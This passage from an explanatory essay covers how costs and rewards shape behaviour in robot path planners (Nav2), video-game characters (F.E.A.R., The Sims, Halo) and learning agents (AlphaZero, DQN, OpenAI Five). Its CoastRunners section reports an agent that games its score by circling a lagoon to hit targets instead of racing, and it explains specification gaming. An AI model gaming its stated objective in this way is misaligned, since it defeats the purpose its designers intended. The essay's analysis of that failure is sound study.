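for entering a cell with cost c, where w is a weight that the engineer sets. A free cell then costs 1, and a cell at 252 costs 1 + w.

Suppose a robot can take a narrow route of 10 cells, each at cost 92, or a clear route of 14 free cells. With k = 10, a cost of 92 means that the robot's centre is 0.30 m from the nearest obstacle and its side is 0.10 m away. The narrow route costs 10 × (1 + 92w/252), or about 10 + 3.65w, and the clear route costs 14. The two costs are equal when w is about 1.1, so the robot takes the narrow route only if w is lower than that.

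The two routes are invented, but Nav2's Smac 2D planner uses this formula in *node_2d.cpp* for the cost of a horizontal or vertical move to a neighbouring cell. A diagonal move costs √2 times as much. The planner's heuristic is the straight-line distance to the goal in cells, which is admissible because no cell costs less than 1 per unit of distance.

That file gives w an initial value of 2.0, but in a recent release of Nav2 the planner's settings replace it with a default of 1.0. At 1.0, the narrow route costs 13.65 and the robot takes it, whereas at 2.0 the route would cost 17.30 and the robot would go round. The robot would change routes at a value of w only just above the default.

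Changing k can have the same effect. If an engineer lowers it from 10 to 3, the cost of each cell in the narrow route rises from 92 to 186. The robot then switches routes at a w of about 0.54, so it takes the clear route at the default weight, provided that the clear route's cells still lie beyond the inflation radius.

NavFn, another planner in the same software, would choose the clear route with its default settings. It uses Dijkstra's algorithm or A*, and Nav2's *navfn.hpp* sets its traversal cost for a cell at 50 + 0.8c. Dividing by 50, the cost of a free cell, gives about 1 + 4c/252, which is equivalent to w = 4. The narrow route then costs about 1,230 and the clear one 700. Two robots with the same sensors, costmap and destination could therefore take different routes if their owners chose different planners and kept the default settings.

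The weight also limits how long a detour a robot will take to avoid a tight space. With w = 1, a passable cell never costs more than 2, so the planner never picks a route more than twice as long as another passable one. With NavFn's costs, the limit is about five times as long.

A comment in Nav2's code explains why NavFn uses a factor of 0.8. NavFn's costs cannot exceed 253, and 0.8 spreads the costmap's values evenly between 50 and that ceiling. A factor of 2 would push every cell with a costmap value of 102 or more up to the ceiling. With k = 3 and r = 0.20 m, that is every cell within half a metre of a wall. The whole width of a metre-wide hallway would then have the same cost, so the planner would not favour the middle.

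Wide areas at cost 0 cause a milder form of the same problem. Many routes across open floor have the same total cost, so the order in which the program lists neighbouring cells affects which route it returns. Steve Macenski complains about this in a comment in Nav2's Smac 2D code and suggests that low costs across the entire map work better than a small inflated band around each obstacle.

The developers of this software separated the objective from the procedure that optimises it. *Node_2d.cpp* contains the movement costs and the heuristic, while the A* search is a separate, reusable component. *Cost-Aware Kinematically Feasible Planning* (2024), which describes the Smac planners, explains that the developers did this so that one search could serve planners with different movements and heuristics.

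### Forbidden cells and expensive cells

A cell with a cost of 252 in Nav2 is undesirable but passable, while one with a cost of 253 is forbidden. The Smac 2D planner discards any cell where the robot would collide before it calculates a travel cost, so lower costs elsewhere on the path can't make up for entering that cell. Nav2's code for NavFn converts both 253 and 254 to a single obstacle value and rescales only the costs from 0 to 252.

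The same boundary appears in the controller, which sets the robot's speed and steering as it follows the route. One of Nav2's controllers scores short candidate movements, and its obstacle check rejects any movement that enters a cell at 253, 254 or 255. Lower values only worsen the movement's score. A value of 255 marks an unknown cell, which NavFn can include in a route if its settings allow. NavFn could therefore return a route across unexplored floor, and this controller would reject movements into the unknown cells until the sensors had filled them in.

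Instead of forbidding cells, a designer could give obstacles a very high cost, much as Shannon gave the king a weight of 200. If the cost of an obstacle exceeded the total for any collision-free route on the map, the planner would never choose a route through one while a collision-free route existed. But if every route were blocked, it would return the lowest-cost route through an obstacle, whereas a planner with forbidden cells would report that it found no route.

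A planner that forbids too many cells closes passages that the robot could use. Suppose a half-open door leaves a gap of 0.50 m for a robot with an inscribed radius of 0.20 m. The robot fits with 5 cm to spare on each side, so its centre can pass through a strip 10 cm wide. If sensor noise marks one extra 5 cm cell on each side as an obstacle, the gap on the map shrinks to 0.40 m and the strip disappears. The planner then chooses a longer route or finds none. Very high cell costs can cause the same detour even when no cell is forbidden.

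Setting w too low leads to scraped walls. When w = 0, the planner minimizes only distance, and the shortest route around a corner runs along the edge of the forbidden cells. The robot's side then passes within a cell's width of the wall, so a small error in steering or estimated position is enough to cause contact.

Setting the inflation radius too small can leave cells at zero cost where the robot would collide. If the inflation radius is 0.10 m and the robot's inscribed radius is 0.20 m, cells 0.15 m from a wall keep a cost of 0, although a robot centred there would hit the wall. Marder-Eppstein and Lu's *inflation_layer.cpp* logs an error in this case, which recommends an inflation radius at least as large as the inscribed radius.

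If a robot isn't round, whether a position is safe can depend on which way the robot faces. Nav2's *Asymmetric Inflation Layer Parameters* gives the example of a robot 1.05 m long and 0.65 m wide. Its inscribed radius is 0.325 m, but its corners are 0.62 m from its centre. With its centre 0.45 m from a wall, it can drive alongside but would hit the wall if it turned on the spot. The costmap gives such a cell a high cost but doesn't rule it out, so the planner has to check the robot's whole outline to tell whether a particular pose is safe. The ROS Wiki explains that the cost values let planners limit this slower check to places where the robot's direction matters.

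### A person and a wall

None of the five named values stands for a person. The inflation code treats all cells with a value of 254 alike, and a test of the ROS obstacle layer describes an observation by its position and height, with no label for what the sensor detected. A standing person therefore almost certainly enters the standard obstacle layer as 254, the same value as a wall. This is an inference from the constants and the test, and a team can change how people are represented by adding a person detector and its own costmap layer.

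If a planner uses the same values for every obstacle, the robot keeps the same clearance from people as from furniture. With r = 0.20 m and k = 10, each cell that leaves the robot 10 cm to spare has a cost of 92, whether the obstacle is a bookcase or someone reading in front of it. An engineer could lower k to 3 so that the robot gives people more room, but this would also raise the cost of cells near walls, and the robot would start to avoid narrow aisles that it could use safely.

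The museum guide robots RHINO and MINERVA, built in the late 1990s, treated visitors as moving obstacles that did not respond to the robot (Eirale, Leonetti and Chiaberge, 2025, *Learning Social Heuristics for Human-Aware Path Planning*). Later researchers built systems that distinguish people from objects and predict where people will walk.

Once a robot can detect people separately, designers can give them their own costs. Trepella, Ostuni and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Crowd*, describe a controller that minimises a sum of terms, one of which comes from an ordinary costmap. Another depends only on the distance D between the robot and each person:

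β · e^(−D²/d₀²)

β sets the size of the charge and d₀ its reach. At a distance of d₀ the charge has fallen to 37% of β, and at twice that distance to about 2%. The controller adds up the charges for everyone nearby, whereas Nav2's inflation layer keeps only the highest. Passing midway between two people therefore costs twice as much as passing one of them at the same distance.

Besides penalizing distance, Trepella and colleagues' controller predicts how people will move in response to the robot and penalizes any braking or swerving the robot would cause. When someone is crossing the robot's path, another term penalizes turning in front of that person instead of behind. Trepella and colleagues report that, in simulated crowds, their controller scored better for social behaviour than other controllers. Designers also chose the measures behind those scores, so the scores are weaker evidence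 about comfort than the reactions of real pedestrians would be.

### Not cutting the queue

Some rules of good behaviour depend on what people are doing, and distance alone can't capture them. Walking between two people in conversation is rude even if there is plenty of room. Eirale and colleagues looked at a robot that has to join a queue. Ordinary A* takes the shortest route to the counter and cuts in at the front. They added a social part to the score:

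f(s) = gₙ(s) + hₙ(s) + w(gₛ(s) + hₛ(s))

The terms marked n are the usual navigation cost and heuristic. The term gₛ is the social cost accumulated along the route so far, and hₛ is an estimate of the social cost still to come. The weight w sets how much social cost counts relative to navigation cost, so setting w = 0 gives ordinary A*.

Suppose that joining at the back takes 6 extra moves and that cutting in has a total social cost of 4. The robot cuts in when 4w is less than 6, or equivalently when w is below 1.5. A higher w prevents this, but if the queue grows until joining at the back takes 20 extra moves, the robot cuts in at any w below 5. The formula penalizes queue-jumping but doesn't forbid it. That could be sensible for a robot carrying urgent medicine, but it also makes the robot more likely to cut in as queues get longer.

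Eirale and colleagues used reinforcement learning to obtain the social terms. They trained an agent on a 30-by-30 grid with a goal in the middle and two people lined up behind it. An invisible box, open only at the back of the queue, surrounded the goal and the people, and the agent was penalized for crossing its sides. The agent learned to estimate its total future reward and the social part alone at the same time, and it chose actions using the total. If it had followed only the social estimate, it would have stayed away from people altogether, because doing so avoids every penalty and that estimate doesn't include anything about reaching the goal.

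After training, Eirale and colleagues discarded the estimate of total reward and passed the estimate of social reward to A*. This estimate counts towards hₛ only above a threshold, so the heuristic has no social part where the estimate does not strongly indicate a queue. The planner then led the robot to the back of the line. It did the same in scenes from a more realistic simulator and on a grid of 100 by 100 cells, where the learned costs had no effect until the robot came near the goal.

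Eirale and colleagues present these proof-of-concept results as drawn routes, without success rates or trials with people. They gave the planner the exact positions of everyone in the queue and of nobody else, while a real lobby also contains people who are just standing around. They also drew the box themselves, so the agent learned where a penalty they had already defined would apply.

The learned heuristic also removes A*'s usual guarantee of finding the lowest-cost route. Above the threshold, hₛ equals the social cost of the current cell, which gₛ has already counted. If the robot has just moved past the neighbours of the last penalized cell, the true remaining social cost is 0, but hₛ can still be positive at the robot's current cell. Because of this overestimate, A* may return a route that looks polite but does not have the lowest combined cost.

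### Keeping to one side

A robot can follow some social conventions without detecting people. Nav2's asymmetric inflation layer makes a robot keep to one side of a corridor by using different values of k, which sets how quickly cost falls with distance from an obstacle, to the left and right of its planned path. The example in Nav2's documentation sets k to 1.0 on the left and 4.0 on the right. Costs fall more slowly with distance from the left wall than from the right wall, so the robot keeps right. Swapping the values makes it keep left.

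If the layer otherwise works like the standard one, the inflation formula gives the size of the shift. In the middle of a corridor 2 m wide, for the documentation's robot with an inscribed radius of 0.325 m, the left wall produces a cost of 128 and the right wall one of 16, and the higher value applies. Moving right lowers the left wall's cost and raises the right wall's until both are about 85. The robot's centre is then 0.60 m from the right wall, a shift of 0.40 m from the middle. With equal values of k, the lowest-cost line would run down the middle.

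Left and right depend on the direction of travel, which the layer takes from the robot's latest planned path. Each plan therefore affects the costs used for the next one. This can make the robot oscillate near the goal, so by default the layer turns off the asymmetry within 1.5 m of it.

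## How characters in video games choose between actions

The program that controls a guard in a video game decides where the guard goes, as a route planner does for a robot, but also when the guard shoots, reloads, hides or opens a door. Many games handle this with a *finite-state machine*, a set of behaviours with hand-written rules for switching between them. Two other methods compare numbers instead. *Goal-oriented action planning* gives each action a cost and looks for the lowest-cost sequence that achieves a goal. *Utility scoring* rates every available action and picks one with a high score.

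### Searching over actions instead of places

Monolith Productions used goal-oriented action planning in F.E.A.R., a 2005 first-person shooter. Orkin (2006) describes the planner in *Three States and a Plan*. He adapted it from STRIPS, a planning system developed at Stanford in 1970. The planner represents the world with a short list of variables, such as whether the character's weapon is loaded and whether the target is dead. A goal is a set of values for some of those variables. Each action has *preconditions* (the values it needs before it can start), *effects* (the values it changes) and a cost.

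The planner uses A* to search through states of the world instead of cells on a map, and actions lead from one state to another. In Orkin's example, a hungry character can order a pizza at a cost of 2 or bake a pie at a cost of 8, so the planner chooses the pizza. If she doesn't have the pizzeria's phone number, the precondition for ordering isn't met, and the planner chooses the pie instead.

Here is an invented guard with three actions and the goal of a dead target:

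| Action | Precondition | Effect | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fire in the open | not in cover | target dead | 4 |
| Take cover | cover nearby | in cover | 2 |
| Fire from cover | in cover | target dead | 3 |

Firing in the open costs 4, while taking cover and then firing costs 5, so the guard stands and shoots. Suppose the designer raises the cost of firing in the open to 6. A suitable heuristic is 3 while the target is alive, because no action that kills it costs less. Firing in the open leads to a state with f = 6 + 0, and taking cover leads to one with f = 2 + 3. The planner explores the state with the lower f, finds that firing from cover reaches the goal at a total cost of 5, and returns that plan, so the guard now takes cover before firing.

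The goal still doesn't include the guard's survival. The designer made the danger of standing in the open part of the cost of firing there, so if there is no cover nearby, the guard fires in the open however high that cost is.

Each character in F.E.A.R. has several goals with priorities, and the planner works on the highest-priority goal it can satisfy. A Cover goal sends a soldier to a cover position, and then the separate KillEnemy goal takes over again, with an action for attacking from cover. A goal in this technical sense doesn't have to be something a person would want. Orkin's diagram includes a Death goal with a priority of 100, compared with 80 for Stunned and 8 for Work. When the player shoots a character who is working at a desk, the planner can satisfy the Death goal by making him slump over it.

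Characters with the same goals can behave very differently if they have different actions available. Orkin gave a soldier, an assassin and a rat the goals Patrol and KillEnemy. The soldier fired his gun, while the assassin dropped from a wall and attacked with his fists. The rat had no attack action, so the planner could not satisfy KillEnemy and the rat kept patrolling.

The planner can also make a new plan when an action fails. If the player holds a door shut, a soldier tries to open it, then kicks it, then dives through a window. The program records each failure in a shared memory so that the planner doesn't repeat the failed action. The planner's description of the world has room for only one target and one weapon, so separate code chooses which enemy and which gun it considers.

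Orkin doesn't claim that these behaviours were impossible with older methods. Monolith had one AI programmer, and the rules for combining dozens of behaviours were becoming unmanageable. With a planner, he could add an action without specifying how it connected to every other action.

### Flanking and teamwork in F.E.A.R.

Players remember F.E.A.R. more for its squads than for its planner. Rock Paper Shotgun's *Why F.E.A.R.'s AI is still the best in first-person shooters* (2017) describes enemies who hunt the player in packs and keep moving to find new angles of attack. In a designer diary on GameSpot, the developers had promised opponents who would flank the player and support their squadmates. In his talk, Orkin lists flanking, coordinated strikes, retreats and calls for reinforcements as complex squad behaviours, but admits that F.E.A.R. had none.

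It had four simple ones. A coordinating program regularly grouped nearby soldiers into squads, and each squad could carry out one behaviour at a time:

- *Get-to-Cover* moved exposed soldiers into cover while one squad member kept firing.
- *Advance-Cover* did the same with cover closer to the player.
- *Orderly-Advance* moved the squad in single file, with each soldier covering the one in front and the last facing backwards.
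- *Search* sent pairs of soldiers through the rooms of an area.

Suppose the player's shots make a soldier's cover useless. The soldier's sensors already keep a list of nearby cover positions. Get-to-Cover picks one that no other squad member is using and orders him there. If a wall blocks the direct route, the path planner sends him around it and he appears on the player's flank. Orkin calls this apparent flanking manoeuvre a side effect of moving to the only valid cover the soldier knew about. For the same reason, two soldiers seem to carry out a pincer attack when Advance-Cover sends them round opposite sides of an obstacle.

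The program explicitly represented some of the teamwork. It assigned one soldier to fire while others moved, and it kept two soldiers from heading for the same place. It had no procedure for flanking, or attacking from the side, but Monolith's level designers planned for it by building combat spaces with several entrances. Orkin wrote the system, so his account is good evidence about how it worked, but he gives no figures for how often these manoeuvres appeared. Whether a program like this has intentions of any kind depends on more than how its behaviour looks.

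The soldiers' spoken lines made the coordination seem more deliberate. One player wrote on a forum that the soldiers gave each other orders and then followed them, but the program chose the lines after the squad behaviour had determined each soldier's actions. When only one member of a squad was left, he called for reinforcements, although Orkin's team had built no mechanism for sending any. The player would meet more enemies later in the level anyway and assume that they had answered the call. Another line, "I've got nowhere to go!", explained why a soldier under fire was staying put, which would otherwise have looked stupid.

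Orkin's team connected these lines of dialogue to the code by hand, and needed a lot of trial and error to stop soldiers from asking a comrade who had just lost his limbs how he was. Orkin later summed up the team's approach to squads as "If the AI didn't say it, it didn't happen" in *Combat Dialogue in FEAR*.

### Needs and advertisements in The Sims

The Sims, a game about running a household, needs a different method because its characters have no enemy to eliminate. They have *motives*, such as hunger and energy, that rise and fall all day. *Jefferson TDR* (Doornbos, 1997), a design document from the game's developer, Maxis, describes an early version of the rule for choosing a character's next action.

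The information about what an object is good for belongs to the object. Each interaction with it has a list of *advertisements*, numbers that say roughly how much it would raise or lower each motive. The program calculates the character's happiness now, calculates it again with the advertised changes added, and subtracts the first figure from the second. Happiness is an average over the motives, but each motive has a cutoff above which further increases count for nothing. The program then reduces the score for distance:

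attenuated score = score / (a × distance + 1)

The number a, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly distance counts for that interaction.

Suppose a character has two motives, food at 30 and energy at 60, both with a cutoff of 80. The character's current happiness is therefore 45. A fridge 10 squares away advertises +40 food, and a bed 2 squares away advertises +40 energy. The parameter a is 0.1 for both.

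| | Fridge | Bed |
|---|---|---|
| Food after | 70 | 30 |
| Energy after | 60 | 100, counted as 80 |
| Happiness after | 65 | 55 |
| Score | 20 | 10 |
| Attenuated score | 10.0 | 8.3 |

The character goes to the fridge. Without the cutoff, the bed would also score 20. Because the bed is closer, distance would reduce its score only to 16.7, and a hungry but fairly rested character would go to bed instead of eating. Moving the fridge to 20 squares away would also change the choice, because distance would reduce the fridge's score to 6.7.

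Doornbos's version always chose the action with the highest score. He noted that if an interaction failed, its score would stay the same and the character would probably keep trying it, so the program might need a record of failures. In PC Gamer's *Will Wright says the original Sims AI was actually too good*, Wright, the lead designer of *The Sims*, recalls that in early versions almost anything the player did was worse than leaving the characters alone, so Maxis made each character choose at random from its top few priorities.

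Designers commonly randomise the choice by making each option's probability proportional to its score. The character would then choose the fridge 55% of the time and the bed 45%. Designers usually remove poor options first, because the small probabilities of many poor options can add up to a large chance that the character does something silly. PC Gamer blames Maxis's change for characters who wet themselves instead of going to the toilet. Such accidents would be a serious failure if the aim were to satisfy the characters' motives, but they give the player something to do.

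### Response curves

The cutoff in The Sims is a simple *response curve*, a function that turns a circumstance into a score. *Improving AI Decision Modeling Through Utility Theory*, GDC Vault's summary of a conference talk, argues for such curves because abrupt yes-or-no rules often produce equally abrupt behaviour. The slides, *Improving AI Decision Modeling*, give the example of a character's anxiety about something up to 100 units away. A threshold rule sets anxiety to 1 at a distance of 30 or less and to 0 beyond that. A straight line sets it to (100 − distance)/100. Other curves raise the distance to a power, so anxiety stays high at greater distances and then falls steeply.

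The shape of the curve relating anxiety to distance determines when the character's behaviour changes. Suppose retreating from an enemy has a score equal to the character's anxiety, and attacking always scores 0.5. With the threshold rule, the character retreats when the enemy is within 30 units. With the straight line, that distance is 50 units, and with the curve 1 − (distance/100)³, it is about 79.

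Most actions depend on several circumstances. *Utility systems*, an online textbook chapter, describes the usual approach, which is to convert each circumstance to a number between 0 and 1 and multiply the numbers. If food is close (0.9) but unappetising (0.2), eating it scores 0.18. A better meal further away might score 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40. A single factor of 0 rules out an action, but multiplying also lowers the scores of actions with many factors. An action with one factor of 0.8 scores 0.8, while an action with five such factors scores only 0.33.

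### Dithering and swamping

Characters *dither* when two actions have nearly equal scores. Suppose eating scores 0.50 and washing 0.49. After a few bites, hunger falls and washing has the higher score, so the character walks to the bathroom. After a little washing, eating has the higher score again. The character can keep walking back and forth between the kitchen and the bathroom, even though it always chooses the action with the higher score.

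The Sims formula helps prevent characters from switching actions partway through, because an object's score rises as the character approaches it. The fridge in the example scores 10 from 10 squares away and 13.3 from 5. Designers can also make the program finish an action before it compares scores again, or favour the current action. A utility-scoring tool by CarlosLab adds 25% to the score of the most recently chosen action, which would raise eating from 0.50 to 0.625. Washing would then have to score above 0.625 to interrupt the meal, but so would fleeing from a fire, so designers need to make urgent actions score high enough to overcome the bonus.

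*Swamping* happens when one need or action outscores everything else most of the time. Sometimes the cause is a mistake of scale. If a designer enters the temperature of food in degrees while every other factor runs from 0 to 1, eating a hot meal will outscore putting out a fire. Converting every factor to the same range fixes this, but the curve that turns a need into a score can still be wrong. Suppose hunger runs from 0 to 1, eating scores the hunger level itself, and the character's other activities score about 0.4. The character stops to eat whenever hunger passes 0.4. If eating scores the cube of hunger instead, the character waits until hunger reaches about 0.74. A starving character still puts eating first, but moderate hunger no longer interrupts its other activities.

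### What designers want from an opponent

Dill (2013) argues in *What is Game AI?* that the purpose of the AI in most video games is to create a particular experience for the player, such as fun, fear, suspense or a feeling of power. He therefore considers counting wins the wrong way to test a new set of numbers for these games, although a chess program's developers can use it. Dill doubts that anyone can write a formula for "fun" or "cool attitude" that an optimiser could use. He prefers methods whose numbers the designer can adjust directly, and wrote in 2013 that very few games used machine learning for their core AI.

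Designers adjust the costs and rewards of a character's actions by hand. They test the game, find the worst behaviour, correct it and test again, because a change that fixes one situation may spoil another. The worst faults are those that look stupid, such as walking into walls, but some reasonable behaviour looks stupid too. People often change their minds, but players tend to see it as a bug when a character does. The game Creatures showed a puzzled icon over a creature's head when it changed its mind, so that the change would look deliberate.

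In *The Illusion of Intelligence*, Butcher and Griesemer report playtests of the shooter Halo that show how loosely a player's impression of an enemy's intelligence can depend on its decision-making code. When enemies were weak, 8% of players rated them very intelligent and 20% rated them not intelligent. When enemies were tough, 43% rated them very intelligent and 0% rated them not intelligent. The slides don't include the number of players or whether anything else changed, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Tough enemies may have seemed more intelligent because they survived longer and had more time to show what they could do. They were no less enjoyable, since 92% of players called their difficulty about right, compared with 52% for the weak ones.

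The Halo team also rejected random choice, which Maxis had used to make The Sims more playable. Butcher and Griesemer wanted players to understand what enemies were doing, and relied on the player's actions and the changing situation to keep fights unpredictable. Odder behaviour was acceptable in The Sims because, according to *Notes from Matt Brown's (EA/Maxis) invited talk*, the game only had to make something interesting happen, and players made up the story themselves.

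Players can object to a computer opponent that seems too skilled. Isegoria's *The AI's Too Good* retells the story of a pool game whose players complained that the computer was too good at leaving the white ball in a convenient place. The program never calculated where the white ball would end up. It could pot a ball from almost anywhere, so almost any position was convenient, and players assumed that it had planned ahead as a person would.

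According to a story that Dill confirmed with Blizzard's Bob Fitch, the computer opponent in the first Warcraft was designed to lose. It created attackers just out of the player's sight until the player's defences were close to collapse, and then stopped, so that players of any ability narrowly won a desperate battle. Dill points out that this works only while players don't know about it, because nobody likes being patronised.

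## What learning agents are rewarded for in games

A designer who wants a guard to use cover can raise the cost of firing in the open and work out what the guard will do. Designers have less direct control over learning agents, because they can see what behaviour the rewards produce only after training. Research teams have rewarded game-playing agents for the final result alone, the game's own score, a weighted list of useful events, or racing fast without breaking the rules of good conduct.

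### Rewarding only the result

DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess, shogi and Go from the final results of games. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) scored each finished game by the rules, with +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Capturing a queen earned no reward. In an 80-move game, the program received only one score, after the last move, which did not show which moves had been good.

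Self-play, in which the program plays both sides, lets it learn from a reward that comes only at the end of a game. A beginner who faced only world champions would lose every game, and a constant reward of −1 gives no reason to prefer one move to another. A program that plays itself always has an opponent of its own strength, even as it improves, and every decisive game gives it examples of both winning and losing play. Even random games sometimes end in checkmate, so the program can start learning without knowing any strategy.

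A neural network spreads the result over the whole game. For each position, it outputs a value v, which estimates z, and a set of probabilities p for the legal moves. Training adjusts the network to reduce

l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

The term (z − v)² is the squared difference between the game's result, z, and the network's estimate, v. Suppose the network gives the same estimate for ten positions, which led to six wins (+1), three draws (0) and one loss (−1). The average squared error is smallest, at 0.45, when the estimate equals the average result, 0.5. An estimate of 0 or 1 would give 0.70. The network thus learns an expected result for positions in the middle of a game, although the rules only score the end.

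The middle term gives the network a training target for every move. Before moving, AlphaZero simulates many continuations, favouring moves that have a high probability, a high value and few earlier visits. The search returns improved move probabilities, π, and training pulls the network's own probabilities, p, towards them. The last term keeps the network's weights, θ, small.

AlphaZero, which learned only from the results of its games, overtook the 2016 version of Stockfish after four hours of training, and then won 28 and drew 72 of 100 games against it. The four hours are a little misleading, because learning this way takes an enormous number of games and Silver and colleagues used 5,000 specialised chips to generate them. Leela Chess Zero still uses this method.

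AlphaZero scores a win as +1 whether it takes 30 moves or 130, and whatever the margin, so its objective does not favour quicker or larger wins. Samuel's program did favour quicker wins, because it reduced scores by depth. Self-play also needs a contest, and a single-player game with a distant exit has no equally weak opponent to beat.

### How discounting shrinks a distant win

AlphaZero's training formula has no discount factor, but most learning agents that play longer games use one. A win worth 1 that lies 500 steps away has a present value of

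0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0066

when γ is 0.99. If the agent can take a coin worth 0.01 on the next step, and doing so locks the exit, the coin is worth 0.0099 now. The best policy takes the coin and gives up the win.

Even smaller rewards can postpone the win. A ten-step detour lowers the win's present value from 0.0066 to 0.0059, so a coin worth 0.001 justifies the detour. If a new coin of that size appears every ten steps, collecting them forever is worth about 0.0095, more than the win. The agent then keeps collecting coins and never wins, although without discounting it would take a thousand coins to equal one win.

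With γ = 0.999, the win is worth 0.61 and the endless coins about 0.10, so the best policy is to head for the exit. But raising γ makes learning harder, because the agent must estimate rewards much further ahead.

### Playing for the score

Many video games keep a score, which gives the agent feedback long before the game ends. DeepMind used these scores to train an agent on games for the Atari 2600, a 1970s console. The agent, later known as DQN (deep Q-network), used a neural network to estimate the return that would follow each joystick action and usually chose the action with the highest estimate.

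The highest possible scores in Atari games range from 10 in Surround to 89 million in Video Pinball, according to *Reward Scale Robustness for Proximal Policy Optimization via DreamerV3 Tricks* (2023). Larger rewards produce larger errors and therefore larger adjustments to the network, so settings that work in one game can fail in another. To use the same settings for all seven of their games, Mnih and colleagues, in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013), replaced every positive reward with +1 and every negative reward with −1 during training, and left zeros alone. The better-known 2015 version of the agent also clipped rewards to between −1 and +1.

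Reward clipping made large and small prizes count the same. *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (2016) reports that in Ms. Pac-Man a pellet is worth 25 points and a ghost at least 100. If the agent has time to eat either three pellets or one ghost, the ghost adds more to the game's score, but the pellets earn three times the clipped reward. Mnih and colleagues recognised that clipping might affect performance for this reason. They trained the agent on clipped rewards but evaluated it on the unmodified game, so the training objective differed from the one they measured.

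Clipping often works anyway, because collecting many small prizes and getting a high score usually require similar skills. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says that clipping is often acceptable for learning robust behaviour, but is not the same as optimising the score. *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025) points out that rewards of 1 and 1,000 may come from very different situations in the game, yet after clipping the agent receives the same reward for both.

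Later methods controlled the size of training adjustments without discarding the size of the rewards. *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* introduced Pop-Art, which rescales the training targets as the network learns. Across 57 games, the typical adjustment varied in size less than a hundredfold with Pop-Art, compared with almost ten-thousandfold with reward clipping.

Another method compresses the estimated return. *Pre-training with Non-expert Human Demonstration for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) gives the function as

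h(z) = sign(z)(√(|z| + 1) − 1) + εz

where ε is a small number. Apart from the last term, a return of 100 becomes about 9 and a return of 1,000 becomes about 31. The larger return stays larger, which clipping each reward to 1 doesn't guarantee. The training procedure reverses the compression before it adds the next raw reward, so a ghost still counts for more than a pellet.

### The boat that never finished

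Keeping the exact score doesn't help if the score measures the wrong thing. In December 2016, Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described such a case in the boat-racing game CoastRunners, in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild*. Most people would take the game's aim to be finishing the course quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. But players score points by hitting targets along the route, not by making progress along it.

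OpenAI included the boat-racing game CoastRunners in an internal set of racing games for measuring learning agents, assuming that the score would reflect the aim of finishing the race. The trained agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing each pass to hit them just as they reappeared. Its average score was about 20% higher than that of human players, even though it repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track.

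Suppose, as an invented example, that a boat hits 40 targets while completing a two-minute race, and a boat circling in the lagoon hits three targets every six seconds. The circling boat hits 60 targets in the same two minutes, so it earns more reward. If the targets did not reappear, circling would yield only three hits, and the agent would have to move on to find more. A bonus for finishing could also change the best policy, but only if its discounted value exceeded that of the targets the boat gave up by ending the race.

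Among human players, the score was probably a reasonable guide to racing skill, because people who want to finish follow the course and better drivers hit more of the targets along it. The agent had no separate reason to finish, so the link between scoring and racing broke once training selected for the score alone. Researchers call it specification gaming or reward hacking when an agent scores well on the stated objective while defeating its purpose. This differs from learning the wrong goal from a correct reward, because here the reward itself was higher in the lagoon.

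DeepMind (2020) describes the same targets as a shaping reward that made going in circles the best policy. OpenAI suggested that a little human feedback on the agent's runs might have prevented the circling. The cause is unusually clear, but one agent in one game can't show how common the problem is.

### A price list for Dota 2

In Dota 2, two teams of five heroes each try to destroy a building called the Ancient in the other team's base. A game can take about 20,000 of the agent's steps, so a reward for winning alone arrives very late. Berner and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe how OpenAI trained OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions, OG, in 2019. They rewarded events that experienced players generally consider good. These are the main rows of their list:

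| Event | Reward | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Winning the game | 5 | whole team |
| Removing all of the Ancient's health | 5 | whole team |
| Destroying a barracks | 6 | whole team |
| Destroying a tower, depending on its position | 2.25 to 4.5 | whole team |
| Gaining the Aegis, an item that revives a hero | 5 | whole team |
| Losing the courier that carries items | −2 | whole team |
| Dying | −1 | that hero |
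| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 | that hero |
| Gaining one unit of gold | 0.006 | that hero |
| Gaining one point of experience | 0.002 | that hero |
| Regaining all of one's health | 2 | that hero |
| Standing in the wrong lane, per second | −0.15 | that hero |

The rewards in these rows are added together. Killing an enemy has a negative reward, −0.6, because the gold and experience it brings are also rewarded. If a kill brings 300 gold and 200 experience, the hero's total reward is 1.8 + 0.4 − 0.6 = 1.6. Without the −0.6, kills would count for more than the team wanted.

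The reward in the health row is also nonlinear. For a hero with a fraction x of its maximum health, Berner and colleagues set the value at (x + 1 − (1 − x)⁴)/2, multiplied by 2. Falling from full health to half lowers the reward by 0.56, while falling from half to zero lowers it by 1.44, so the same injury is penalized more when the hero is already weak. They set this function once and never tuned it.

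Three adjustments then change what each hero receives. The game is *zero-sum*, because one team's win is the other's loss, but the raw rewards are not. If all ten heroes gather 100 gold, each earns 0.6, yet neither team is closer to winning. Berner and colleagues therefore subtracted the enemy team's average reward from every hero's reward, which reduces all ten rewards to 0 in this example. If a hero gathers 100 gold while the enemies gain nothing, the hero keeps the full 0.6 and each enemy loses a fifth of that.

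Heroes grow much stronger during a game, and late fights would otherwise produce most of the reward. Every reward except the one for winning is therefore multiplied by 0.6 for each ten minutes of play:

ρ ← ρ × 0.6^(T/10 min)

This scaling also means that a barracks, which the list values above a win, becomes worth less than a win later in the game. After 30 minutes, the barracks is worth 6 × 0.216 = 1.3, while the win is still worth 5.

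The last adjustment, *team spirit*, determines how far heroes share their rewards. If a hero's own reward is ρᵢ and the team's average is ρ̄, the hero receives

rᵢ = (1 − τ)ρᵢ + τρ̄

If one hero earns 2 and the other four earn nothing, the hero keeps all 2 when τ = 0. When τ = 0.5, that hero receives 1.2 and each teammate receives 0.2. When τ = 1, all five receive 0.4. Setting τ = 1 matches the goal of team success, but a hero rewarded for a teammate's good shot can't easily tell which of its own actions helped. Berner and colleagues therefore used a lower τ early in training, when heroes were still learning to fight.

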